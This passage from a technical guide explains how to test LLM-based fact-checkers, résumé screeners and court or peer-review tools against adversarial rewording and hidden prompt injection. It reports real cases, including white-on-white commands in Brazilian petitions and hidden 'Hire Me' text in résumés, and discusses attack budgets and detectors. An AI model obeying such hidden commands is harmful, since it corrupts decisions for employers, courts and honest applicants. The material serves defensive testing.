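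The choice of surrogate can determine the result. The older word-swapping attacks in Bethany and colleagues' comparison used a small classifier with no search stage as the surrogate, and they rarely transferred to modern pipelines. Ou and colleagues' attacker used a surrogate that searched the web, as its targets did, and its attacks transferred more often. The attack methods also differed, so these results can't show how much the surrogate mattered, but a surrogate with the same stages as the target is the safer choice.

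### Why repeated tries don't follow the simple formula

If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance that all *k* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With *p* at 5 percent, this gives the earlier figure of 40 percent for ten tries, and 64 percent for twenty.

Tries on the same input are not independent. Suppose 10 claims out of 100 each have a 50 percent chance of flipping per try, and the other 90 never flip. The average chance per try is 5 percent, but even unlimited tries can flip only 10 percent of the claims. An attacker's versions also resemble one another, so whatever made one fail is likely to make the next one fail. Extra tries help more when the attacker learns from failures, or when the pipeline sometimes changes its answer to an identical input.

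The attack by Bethany and colleagues on Verifact shows how misleading the formula can be. It succeeded in about 40 percent of cases within ten tries, which matches the formula's prediction for a 5 percent chance per try. But if the tries had been independent, 46 percent of those successes would have come in the first four, and the actual share was 60 to 75 percent, depending on the target. Bethany and colleagues estimate that going beyond ten tries would add less than 2 percentage points, while the formula predicts 24 more points from the next ten.

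In a sample from Hu and colleagues, a single proposal flipped 13.1 percent of decisions. If tries were independent, that rate would flip about 97 percent within 24 queries, but the searches that ended within 24 queries flipped only 29 percent. A tester should therefore run the full number of tries and record how many inputs have flipped after each one, rather than extrapolate from a single attempt.

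### The conditions in three studies

The studies by Bethany, Ou and Hu and their colleagues simulate quite different people.

| Condition | Bethany and colleagues | Ou and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text the attacker controls | The claim | The claim | Part of the input, or the answer options in three of the twelve methods |
| Feedback during the search | True or false, from the target | Verdict and explanation, from a surrogate | Probabilities, often with a confidence score, from the target |
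| Tries per input | 10 | Up to 10 rounds on the surrogate | 64 to 1,024 for each method |
| Closest real situation | A user of a fact-checking service that limits requests | Someone who rehearses a claim and then publishes it | A developer with an account for the same commercial model |

The attack by Bethany and colleagues cost 30 to 50 cents per claim in fees for the attacking model, so the cost would hardly deter someone who expects to gain much from the decision. The practical limit is the number of submissions the operator accepts.

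Ou and colleagues' attacker could in principle query the surrogate without limit, but they stopped after ten rounds because further rounds brought diminishing gains. The attack succeeded 37 percent of the time on the surrogate and 19 to 31 percent of the time on the three real targets. A tester who reported only the surrogate's figure would overstate the danger, at least for targets like these.

The generous access in Hu and colleagues' study is more realistic than it looks, because anyone who can buy access to the same model can see its probabilities, even if a service hides them. The buyer still has to guess what question the service asks the model. Hu and colleagues developed altered requests using one of their own questions, then tried them on Agentgateway, an open-source filter that asks Jev different questions. One harmful request that the filter had blocked got through once it was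 altered. The researchers had already screened the altered requests on a copy of the filter, so this result shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

The success rates in these studies should not be ranked together, because a pipeline is more vulnerable if ten blind guesses can overturn 30 percent of its correct decisions than if doing so takes hundreds of guided guesses.

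### Two attackers worked through

A job applicant wants an interview, controls her résumé, and submits it once. A rejection email weeks later comes too late to help her revise it. But before applying, she can paste the advertisement into a public chatbot, ask it to score her résumé from 0 to 100, and revise until the score is high. She sees the chatbot's scores and reasons, and can try as many times as she has patience for.

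To simulate this applicant, the tester picks a public model other than the pipeline's own, writes plausible scoring instructions without looking at the real ones, and allows perhaps 50 rounds of revision. The tester submits only the final version to the pipeline, because submitting the best five and counting any success would give the applicant five tries instead of one. The tester should repeat the exercise with several public models, because real applicants will use different ones.

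Even if each applicant can submit only once, the employer may still face many attempts. If 40 of the 400 applicants rehearse and each has a 5 percent chance of an undeserved pass, the employer can expect two such passes. The limit of one submission also weakens if many employers use the same screening product, since someone who applies to 50 of them gets 50 decisions.

Someone who posts false claims from many accounts, by contrast, controls the post and sees only whether it stays up, which is decision-only feedback. If he has 20 accounts and each survives five removals, he has 100 tries per claim, ten times as many as in Bethany and colleagues' test. He also loses nothing by experimenting on the real target, because the first version to survive is already published.

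The tester should give this attacker about 100 tries on a copy of the pipeline and return only "removed" or "still up", plus any removal notice that names the broken rule. If the platform links accounts or blocks near-duplicates, the test should include those controls, since they reduce the number of tries a real attacker gets. In discussing attempts to copy models, Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around query limits, so the tester shouldn't assume one account per person. Once a wording survives, the attacker can reuse its pattern for other claims, so the tester should check how many of those pass on the first try.

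If the same person wanted to swamp the moderators, the tester would fix the number of posts per day instead of the number of tries per claim, and count how many posts reach a human moderator.

### Tests that are too weak or too strong

A weak test can give an owner a reason to stop looking for vulnerabilities. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that passed tests against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. In one case, researchers got past 13 defences with attacks designed specifically for them.

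An attacker with generous access still needs a good method for the test to be strong. Hu and colleagues allowed 1,024 queries for changing characters and 96 for inserting a flawed argument, but the arguments flipped about three times as large a share of decisions. In Bethany and colleagues' test of ICL, the attacker's success rate rose from 20 to 30 percent when it could use its full record of failures, with the same feedback and budget.

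A test that assumes too strong an attacker can lead a company to spend money on the wrong defences. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, not mathematical optimisation. A company that had spent its budget on resisting white-box attacks might have missed these samples.

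That evidence is incomplete because any attack that fooled the detector into a confident answer would not have been among the uncertain samples. Language models have also made automated search easier, so attackers may not keep using simple methods. White-box tests are still useful for showing how a system or defence holds up in the worst case, but the owner can't tell from a failure whether an applicant with a chatbot could cause it too.

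A practical plan is to test the expected attacker first and then relax one limit at a time. If the attack success rate rises from 5 to 30 percent once the attacker sees the model's probabilities, hiding them is probably worth the cost, provided that the attacker can't get them from the same model elsewhere. If the rate barely changes, the owner can spend the money on fixing another weakness.

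## Making test cases whose correct answer stays the same

When an input altered by a simulated attacker changes the pipeline's decision, the pipeline has failed only if the correct answer stayed the same. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacks on text classifiers, includes one that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic". A classifier that then rates the text as positive is correct, but a program that only counts changed decisions would record a successful attack.

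A test case can change in meaning and still have the same correct answer. For example, adding a sentence about a customer's holiday to her insurance claim doesn't affect whether the policy covers her spoiled food. Fact-checking allows fewer such changes, because the pipeline judges the claim itself. Suppose the governor in the earlier example cut school funding by 10 percent. "The governor cut school funding by a third" is false, but removing "by a third" makes it true.

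Invalid rewrites, which change the correct answer, are especially common among an attack's apparent successes because the easiest way to change a good classifier's answer is to change the correct one. For example, an attack might produce 1,000 rewrites, of which 900 keep the correct answer and 100 change it. The pipeline errs on 45 of the 900 and correctly gives the new answer on 80 of the 100. An automatic check then removes 90 percent of the invalid rewrites and none of the valid ones. Only 10 of the remaining 910 rewrites are invalid, about 1 percent, but they account for 8 of the 53 apparent successes, or 15 percent. A check that leaves very few invalid rewrites overall can therefore still allow enough of them through to inflate the attack success rate.

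### Similarity scores

Most studies start with embedding similarity because it is cheap. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with related content tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors *u* and *v* align:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that they point the same way. The tester sets a threshold and discards any rewrite that scores below it.

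A one-word negation usually passes an embedding similarity check. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) tested all-mpnet-base-v2, the embedding model that Bethany et al. and Ou et al. both used, and found that sentences had similarity scores between 0.6 and 1 with their negations. Bethany et al.'s threshold of 0.61 would reject hardly any of these negations. Negating a sentence can even raise the score. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about research grants scored 0.96 with a different embedding model, and 0.98 after the researchers negated one of them.

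Similarity scores follow wording as well as meaning. Changing a word or two can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly all of its words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a guard meant to detect rewrites that changed an instruction. It let through all 56 edits that broke the meaning. The guard's threshold was 0.60, and none of the 56 scored below 0.83. One that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. The edits hardest to tell from faithful rewrites were those that changed quantities or weakened obligations from "must" to "should".

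Frias worked alone with small sets of examples, and the guard used a different embedding model from the one in the fact-checking studies. Embeddings also capture some differences in meaning. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, the two best models ranked the paraphrase higher 79 to 90 percent of the time. But no single threshold worked well across different amounts of shared wording, so a tester who raises the threshold may reject true paraphrases before rejecting reversals.

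BERTScore compares two texts piece by piece. It pairs each token (a word or part of a word) in one text with the most similar token in the other, then averages the similarities. For an original with tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₘ and a rewrite with tokens *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, one direction is

$$R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\cos(w_i,v_j)$$

The same calculation from the rewrite to the original gives *P*, and the usual score combines them as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

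Changing a single number barely moves such an average. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) report a score of 0.97 between a sentence about a 2 percent revenue increase and the same sentence with 20 percent. They also found that "Revenue increased by 4%" scored as more similar to a 40 percent increase than to a 3.56 percent increase, because the software splits "3.56" into several tokens, while "4" and "40" look alike and match well. Negation causes a similar problem. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports that scores fell for other kinds of damage but stayed relatively high for negated sentences.

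BERTScore also makes the opposite mistake of treating equivalent phrases as different. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced it, reports that the measure failed to match 5ft 11in with 1.80 metres.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Two claims say the same thing if each entails the other. Natural language inference models test for entailment by sorting a pair of texts into entailment, contradiction or neutral. In principle they catch both edits that similarity scores miss, because a claim contradicts the original if it is negated or gives a different exact number.

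Checking that a rewrite keeps a claim's meaning requires testing entailment in both directions. "The governor cut school funding by a third" entails "The governor cut school funding", but the second claim does not entail the first. A one-way test could therefore accept a rewrite that turns a false claim into a true one.

The two-way test also rejects many harmless rewrites. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired the shortest and longest correct answers to each of 1,000 questions, such as "Charles Darwin" and a full sentence that adds the year he published his book. The average entailment probability over both directions was only 0.291. This strictness is a defect for a question-answering system but has some merit for a fact-checker, because the added date could be wrong.

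Entailment models also make plain errors. They often treat an accusation or a reported statement as a fact, according to *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026). In the audit by Frias, an entailment model scored 0.83 at separating faithful rewrites from broken ones on one set of examples, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.53 on a set written in a separate session. The second score has a wide margin of error (0.36 to 0.71), so it is weak evidence about entailment models in general, but it is still a good reason to test a check on someone else's examples before relying on it.

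### Asking a model whether the assertion survives

A language model can read both versions and answer yes or no on whether they make the same core assertion. This catches many reversals that a similarity score would pass. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024) found low error rates for language models on such comparisons, but some pairs were misjudged with every prompt tested. In one pair, the first sentence called something a significant threat and the second denied it, yet every prompt produced the verdict "paraphrase". Some harmless switches from active to passive voice produced the opposite error.

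To judge such a checker, researchers compare it with people and usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. With *p*ₒ as the observed agreement and *p*ₑ as the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Two checkers who each accept a random 90 percent of rewrites will agree 82 percent of the time, but their kappa will be zero because kappa corrects for chance agreement. Fleiss' kappa extends this correction to more than two checkers.

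In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a small Google model and two people judged 150 examples for semantic equivalence. The model's kappa was 0.680 with one person and 0.639 with the other, and the two people's kappa with each other was 0.634. The model therefore agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other, though this partly reflects how often people disagree about what counts as the same meaning.

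Results on ordinary paraphrases are better but less informative for a tester. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a model judge rejected only 5 of 2,400 rewrites and matched human annotations 94 percent of the time, but those rewrites had not been selected for their ability to change a verdict.

A stricter option is to require several models to agree. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) did this in one of its checks and also had humans annotate about 1,250 pairs. Models often share errors, so unanimous agreement offers less protection than it would if their errors were independent.

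### What to ask human reviewers

Some early studies of word-swapping attacks asked people whether the original and altered texts were "similar". *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) objected that people may call two sentences similar because they differ by only a few words, and proposed asking directly whether the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that, for every attack it studied, crowdworkers tended to disagree that the new word kept the meaning. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) estimated a "real" attack success rate, which counts only the successes that human readers accept.

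In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people who saw a classifier's response to each edit found many word substitutions that fooled it and kept the text's meaning.

The most direct way to check that a rewrite keeps the same correct answer is to ask reviewers the question the pipeline has to answer. *TCAB* had workers rate the sentiment or toxicity of the altered text and then compared their ratings with the original label. For a fact-checker, reviewers would check the rewritten claim afresh, which takes longer than comparing two sentences but would catch the missing "by a third". Reviewers should not know whether the rewrite fooled the pipeline. It also helps to include some unaltered pairs, as *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) did, because any difference people report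 between identical texts is noise. That paper suggests long texts may have made the comparison harder, so a reviewer of a two-page résumé should probably see the changes highlighted.

Human reviewers should spend their time on the successful attacks, where invalid cases are concentrated. If they reject 12 of 100 randomly chosen successes, the true share of invalid ones is probably between 7 and 20 percent. A reported attack success rate of 40 percent would then fall to about 35 percent, with a plausible range of 32 to 37 percent.

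### How three studies checked their cases

Bethany and colleagues required every rewrite to score at least 0.61 on embedding similarity and 0.77 on BERTScore, and to pass a GPT-4o check that the core assertion was unchanged. A separate model check covered grammar and readability. Three annotators judged 200 pairs of original and rewritten claims, and the researchers used these judgments to choose thresholds for the two scores that kept false acceptances low. The annotators' Fleiss' kappa was 1.0 for coherence but 0.610 for equivalence, which is respectable but leaves considerable disagreement.

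The 200 pairs came from validation data, and Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the successful attack outputs by hand. They also acknowledge that GPT-4o both wrote and checked the rewrites, and argue that the two similarity scores compensate for any bias this causes. That argument is not very convincing, because both scores can miss a negation or a changed number. Successful rewrites had an average BERTScore of about 0.84, well above the threshold, but a high BERTScore is poor evidence that a rewrite preserved a fact. This applies both to their version of BERTScore and to the one Huang and colleagues tested, although the two use different models and scales, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

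After the search finished, Hu and colleagues checked whether each variant's reference answer still held. DeepSeek Flash, which had generated most of the edits, judged each variant three times, and the majority verdict decided. Variants that at least one tested model had misclassified were then judged by stricter criteria. Those that failed were removed only if GPT-6.1, a model from another company, confirmed the verdict. The first stage removed 890 variants, the stricter stage removed 1,191, and a mechanical rule removed another 135, leaving 5,586 of 7,802.

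The review made the most difference to a method that adds answer options meant to be wrong in one detail. Many of the new options restated the correct answer, so a model that chose one was right. Without the review, the method's attack success rate would have been 38.4 percent instead of 8.3 percent.

| Attack method | Success rate before review | Success rate after review |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss answer options | 38.4% | 8.3% |
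| Synonym substitution | 27.5% | 9.1% |
| Character edits | 41.2% | 24.1% |
| Flawed argument | 79.6% | 77.2% |
| Command posing as an administrator's notice | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| All twelve methods | 55.1% | 46.3% |

The last figure excludes the discarded variants, so it measures the chance that a valid variant works. Counting them as failed attacks lowers the overall rate to 32.3 percent, which is the chance that this attacker, aiming at a given question, produces a variant that is both valid and successful.

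Language models did all the reviewing, and there is little evidence that they did it well. Hu and colleagues compared each stage's decisions with labels that Claude Opus 5.5, also a language model, had given to 52 variants. The first stage agreed with 75 percent of the labels, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.14. The strict stage's kappa was 0.41, but the researchers had used the same labels to tune its instructions. The number of remaining invalid cases is therefore uncertain, though the large gaps between methods probably don't depend on it.

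The reference answers deserve similar caution, because 586 of the 862 were the tested model's own stable answers over ten runs. The model originally supplied 591 answers. Three language-model agents, working blind, agreed with 584 of them, and five of the seven they disputed turned out to be wrong. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check would have missed any error that the agents shared with the tested model. The model's mistake would then count as a correct decision, and an attack that corrected it would count as a success.

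Ou and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on validity checks. Their full system checked each rewrite's meaning during the search and again at the end, and they compared it with a version that had only the final check. Without the check during the search, the share of changed verdicts on the surrogate rose slightly, from 42.1 to 43.3 percent, but the share of valid successes fell from 36.6 to 23.1 percent. Nearly half the changed verdicts failed the final check, compared with about an eighth in the full system. Without a final check, the worse attack would have appeared better. The experiment also shows that a validity check can strengthen an attack, because it keeps the search from using its tries on invalid rewrites.

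The final check was looser than the one used during the search. The similarity threshold dropped from 0.85 to 0.7, and the rewrite and the original no longer had to entail each other, as long as the rewrite did not contradict the original. Ou and colleagues justify this by saying that misleading a fact-checker often requires subtle shifts in meaning, and they had people validate the cases that met only the looser standard. Those successes therefore depend on the human judgments, and the paper does not report how often the judges agreed.

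### When a rewrite adds "reportedly"

Hedging is the hardest case for all these checks. Bethany and colleagues found that successful rewrites contained more words such as "might", "some", "reportedly" and "potentially" than the original claims did. Ou and colleagues list conditional or speculative phrasing among their attack strategies and define it as leaving the claim's truth value unchanged, but whether it does depends on the hedge. For example, if the mayor took no bribe, "The mayor took a bribe" is false, but "The mayor reportedly took a bribe" is true if there were reports that he did.

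| Rewrite | What makes it literally true | Is the correct answer still "false"? |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor reportedly took a bribe | Someone reported it | Depends on the labelling rule |
| The mayor might have taken a bribe | The evidence doesn't rule it out | Often not |
| Some officials took bribes | Other officials did | Not if others did |

It is reasonable to treat "X reportedly happened" as the same claim as "X happened". Readers may come away believing the same thing, and a fact-checker that let through every rumour with "reportedly" attached would be useless. PolitiFact's entries often begin with "Says", and it rates what the person said, not whether he said it. But a careful writer uses "reportedly" to avoid vouching for X, so a judging model that finds the reports and answers "true" has read the sentence correctly.

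Automatic checks won't settle whether an edit has changed the correct answer. Adding one word barely affects a similarity score, and entailment models and language models both tend to confuse a report with a fact. Even a faultless entailment model would pass many hedged claims under the looser rule that Ou and colleagues used in the end. For example, *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) labels a pair neutral when a word such as "might" blocks entailment without creating a contradiction. The stricter two-way test would reject that pair.

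Hedging a claim makes it easier for the claim to be true, so when a pipeline's verdict changes from "false" to "true" after a hedge, the correct answer may have changed too. But if the mayor did take a bribe, a pipeline that labels "The mayor might have taken a bribe" as false is plainly wrong. Most of the claims that Bethany and colleagues attacked were false, so most of their successful attacks probably changed the verdict from "false" to "true", which leaves the correct answer in doubt.

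The paper describes its rewriting patterns as stylistic rather than semantic, which is hard to accept for hedges such as "might" and "some". But its word counts are totals across many rewrites and don't show how many successes depended on a hedge, so nobody can calculate a corrected rate from them. If a quarter of the successes against Verifact were invalid, the attack success rate would drop from 40 to 30 percent. It would fall to the best older method's 2 percent only if about 95 percent of the successes were invalid. The finding that whole-sentence rewriting beats word-swapping on this pipeline is therefore fairly safe, but the 40 percent is better read as an upper estimate of the attack's success rate.

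A tester can avoid much of this problem by writing down, before the attack starts, whether the pipeline should judge the hedged statement or the rumour inside it. The judging model needs the same rule in its instructions, or the test will penalise it for breaking a rule it was never given. Human reviewers can then apply the rule to every successful attack that contains a hedge, and the tester can report the attack success rate with and without those cases.

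## Testing document intake for text that people cannot see

Hidden text is easier to judge than a reworded claim. If the owner has decided that only the visible page counts, a résumé should get the same decision with or without an invisible list of skills. Finding the hidden text is harder, because the document looks the same to a person either way.

### How a file becomes model input

A PDF stores characters along with their fonts, sizes, colours and positions, which a viewer uses to draw the page. Text extraction software collects the characters but usually ignores how they look. The judging model can therefore receive hidden text as ordinary words, including text that is white on a white background, too small to read, behind a picture or beyond the edge of the page.

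A scanned page is a picture, so the pipeline needs optical character recognition (OCR), which identifies letters by their shapes. OCR normally misses text that doesn't show on the page, but it also misreads letters, and someone can design an image to cause such errors. Many scanners store the recognised text in an invisible layer to make the file searchable. A pipeline that reads this layer takes in any OCR errors stored there.

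Some intake software also passes a file's metadata, such as its title, author and comments, to the model. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a guidance note for judges in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, lists metadata and zero-width characters among the places where someone can hide commands.

If a document exceeds the pipeline's length limit, the software truncates it, often at the end, so a recruiter might read twelve pages when the model received only eight. Hidden text also counts towards the limit, so it can push visible text out of the model's input.

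### Hidden text in real résumés

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, researchers from Duke University, three other US universities and the recruitment platform hireEZ searched 196,682 résumés. Their main detector used rules to find text that was tiny, faint or close to the background colour. A language model then classified each passage as attempted manipulation or an accident.

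The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1 percent. In more than 90 percent of these, the hidden text contained only data, such as lists of skills, invented experience or requirements copied from a job advertisement. In the other 140 or so, it contained a command, such as "Hire Me".

The 1 percent figure is uncertain, and the true share could be slightly lower or as high as 4 percent. Manual checks suggest that 86 percent of the detector's flags were right, which would lower the figure to about 0.9 percent. The researchers nevertheless call their estimate a lower bound, because the detector may have missed some cases. They inspected 100 résumés that both this detector and a second one had passed and found nothing hidden, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. Among the 61,151 résumés that both detectors passed, that would be roughly 1,800 missed cases, compared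 with about 720 real ones that the detectors found in the same sample.

According to the study's abstract, hidden text has become noticeably more common over the past one to two years, but the rate peaked in 2024 in its detailed results. In the dataset that covers the longer period, the rate was between 0.6 and 0.8 percent from late 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2 percent in 2024, and fell to 0.67 percent in late 2025. In the other dataset, the estimated number of altered résumés kept growing because more people applied. Applicants were already hiding keywords in 2019, presumably to fool keyword searches.

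The résumés came without hiring decisions, and the researchers chose not to test a live pipeline, so the study doesn't show whether hidden text gets anyone an interview. Barach cites controlled experiments in which injected self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the applicants were of similar quality and few of them used it, but the benefit disappeared when many did. A tester should therefore place one altered résumé among several from similar applicants.

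### Hidden commands in court filings

The two lawyers fined in Parauapebas represented a machine operator who was suing a farm for unpaid overtime and other money. Their petition contained white text on a white background that instructed any AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge its documents. TNOnline's *Advogadas são multadas por tentativa de manipular IA para obter vantagem* reports a fine of R$84,200, a tenth of the sum at stake.

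*Nota Técnica* (2026), from the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees Brazil's courts, records that the Galileu system blocked the suspect content and that the judge then checked it. Folhapress' *Juiz pune advogadas que usaram comando oculto de IA para manipular decisão* (2026) reports that the ruling found no concrete harm to the proceedings. Because Galileu blocked the text, nobody learned whether the instruction would have affected a draft ruling.

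CNJ reports that a few days later, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice announced that it had found hidden commands in petitions in its own cases. In *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, Maia (2026) reports that a Supreme Court justice fined another lawyer R$5,000. In a US case described in 404 Media's *person hides prompt injection in legal filing*, the court became suspicious because two filings seemed to have extra white space. Courts can only report the attempts they notice, so we can infer little from these cases about how many go undetected.

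### Hidden commands in scientific papers

Some scientists use language models to review papers, which gives authors a similar opportunity to hide instructions. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) cites a 2025 *Nature* report of submissions containing instructions in white text. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct. An early survey by Lin found many papers with such instructions, but *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) points out that the survey did not test whether they worked.

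Controlled tests have found effects of very different sizes. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a general instruction to be more positive raised scores modestly and barely changed the content of the reviews, so an editor checking such a review for manipulation would probably notice nothing. The instruction worked best at the edges of the document, and in one such position 62.7 percent of papers received a score of 8. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* cites an experiment in which hidden text pushed acceptance scores to nearly 100 percent in susceptible models.

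Average scores can hide these effects. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested several reviewing systems on 50 rejected papers, with manipulative text inserted after the conclusion. The study's own system had the smallest average change in score, but the changes had a standard deviation of 2.46 by one measure, so some papers' scores must have changed a lot. Scores from another system, AgentReview, barely changed, but the researchers attribute this to the system giving nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6. A tester should therefore also count how many decisions change.

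### Running an intake test

The tester first saves the text exactly as the judging model receives it, after extraction, merging and truncation. The tester then turns each page into an image, reads the image with OCR and compares the two texts. Words that appear only in the model's input may be hidden text or metadata. Words that appear only on the page never reached the model, perhaps because they were truncated or were part of a picture.

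Some differences between the extracted text and the OCR output are harmless, because OCR misreads letters and extraction software may mix up the lines of a two-column page. The comparison therefore has to ignore small differences, but a rule that ignored anything under five words would miss hidden text such as "Hire Me". A person should also look at a sample of pages, because OCR may read faint text that a human would overlook.

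The second detector in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* used a model that could read both images and text to make this comparison. About 93 percent of its flags were correct, compared with 86 percent for the rule-based detector. It took 25 seconds per résumé instead of 1.35 and cost 1.3 cents instead of a hundredth of a cent. Screening 400 applications this way would cost an employer about five dollars and take less than three hours. The detector also sometimes flagged plainly visible text as hidden.

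In one dataset of 83,277 résumés, only 62,029 got a valid result from both detectors, mainly because the slower one ran out of time on unusually long or complicated files. The tester should include such files and see whether the pipeline treats an unchecked document as clean. If it does, an applicant could avoid the check by submitting a longer file.

To measure how well the pipeline handles hidden text, the tester needs files with known differences. For example, the tester can make an altered copy of each of 200 ordinary documents and record exactly what changed. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026), the final version of the council's guidance, suggests tests with tiny or low-contrast type, invisible layers, overlapping objects, comments, metadata, text outside the visible page and images that cause OCR errors. Most of the altered résumés should contain hidden data, as real ones do. The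 set also needs harmless files with watermarks, decorative templates or searchable scans, because a detector exposed only to plain documents may raise many more false alarms in use.

For each altered file, the tester records whether the hidden passage reached the judging model, whether the pipeline flagged it, and whether the final decision changed. If the extraction software drops the passage, the file is harmless for now, but a software update could let the passage through. The worst result is an unflagged passage that changes the decision. A passage that reaches the model without changing the decision still deserves attention, because it might change the decision on another file.

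The choice of original documents affects how many decisions an attack can change. *Trojan Horses in Recruiting* (2026) hid a command in the CV of a supermarket cashier competing with a highly qualified computational linguist. A command that gets the cashier selected must be powerful, but a hidden list of skills might only raise a score from 69 to 71, which would change the decision only for an applicant near the cutoff. The test set should therefore include borderline applicants as well as clearly unsuitable ones. The tester should also submit the unaltered copies several times, since some decisions change without any attack.

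### When false alarms outnumber real finds

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 files, of which 100 are altered. A detector that catches 90 percent of the altered files and wrongly flags 2 percent of the clean ones will flag 90 altered files and 198 clean ones. Fewer than a third of those 288 flags are correct. If staff spend two minutes on each flagged file, the review takes almost ten hours, most of it spent on honest applicants.

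In general, if a share π of files is altered, the detector catches a share *r* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *a* of clean files, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)a}$$

In the example, *a* has to fall to about 0.9 percent before half the flags are right. If half the files in the test set were altered, 98 percent of the same detector's flags would be right. Test reports should therefore give *r* and *a* separately, so that the owner can work out how many flags would be right for the share of altered files it expects.

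False-alarm rates can be much lower. Based on manual checks, the rule-based résumé detector wrongly flagged an estimated 110 of about 61,000 clean résumés, or 18 in every 10,000.

The same researchers built a set of 10,000 résumés with 100 altered ones and tested three general-purpose detectors of injected commands on it. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Altered résumés found, out of 100 | Clean résumés flagged, out of 9,900 |
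|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 7 | 5 |
| PromptGuard | 5 | 6 |
| DataSentinel | 87 | More than 9,000 |

The researchers' own two detectors had already caught all 100 altered résumés, so the set can't show how well the general-purpose tools would do on résumés that those two missed. It does show why searching for command phrases works badly here. One real résumé contained the hidden words "Build Tools: Ant, Maven, Gradle", which would be normal in an engineer's visible list of skills, so only comparing the text with the visible page reveals a problem. A perfect filter for commands would have caught only about 7 percent of the 2,030 résumés flagged in the main study.

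Comparing the extracted text with the page does not catch invented skills or commands that an applicant writes in visible text. The tester has to measure how such text affects the judging model.

### Why hidden text does not prove intent

Many hidden passages have innocent causes. In the résumé study, typical false alarms came from decorative text in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by conversion software, and unusual headers and footers. Searchable scans also contain an invisible text layer, added deliberately to help readers.

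Even when someone has clearly hidden a command on purpose, the file doesn't show who did it. An applicant may have used a template or paid someone else to write the résumé. One of the two lawyers in Parauapebas says she worked in other areas of law and had no access to the case file before the ruling, according to TARDE's *Advogadas são condenadas e afastadas após uso de IA em ação judicial*.

The intended target can be unclear too. O Liberal's *OAB do Pará suspende advogadas que usaram 'código invisível' para enganar IA* reports that the state bar suspended both lawyers for 30 days. They deny trying to manipulate a judge and say they aimed the command at the written defence, which the opposing lawyers would draft. The command's wording gives this some support, since contesting a petition is the defendant's job. TNOnline reports that the judge thought the lawyers meant to influence any AI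 used by the other side or by the court. The hidden command was deliberate on either account, but it was an attack on the court's own pipeline only if the judge was right.

CIJMG describes hidden commands as inherently intentional, yet it advises judges to ask the party whether a petition contains one before imposing a fine for contempt. The same note offers judges a protective instruction under which an AI tool that finds a hidden command drafts a section condemning the party and setting the maximum fine. A false alarm could therefore put a penalty for an innocent party into the draft before anyone has asked that party for an explanation.

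In the résumé study, reviewers confirmed all 100 sampled cases that both detectors had flagged. They confirmed 60 percent of the cases that only the rule-based detector had flagged and 48 percent of those that only the other had flagged. A single flag may justify withholding a passage from the judging model, but it is weak grounds for accusing anyone. CNJ recommends separating suspect text from the model's main input, recording where it came from and why the software set it aside, and keeping it for a person to review. An employer that did the same could score the visible résumé and ask the applicant about the text that was set aside.

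## Testing evidence search with reworded claims and planted documents

Even visible text can mislead a pipeline through its wording. In a fact-checker, the wording of a claim affects which evidence the search finds and how the judging model compares the claim with that evidence.

Suppose someone rewords "The governor cut school funding by a third" as "The state's chief executive presided over a one-third reduction in appropriations for public education". A search for the new version may return budget tables and miss the news story that disproves the claim. If the search does find the story, the judging model must still recognise that both texts describe the same cut.

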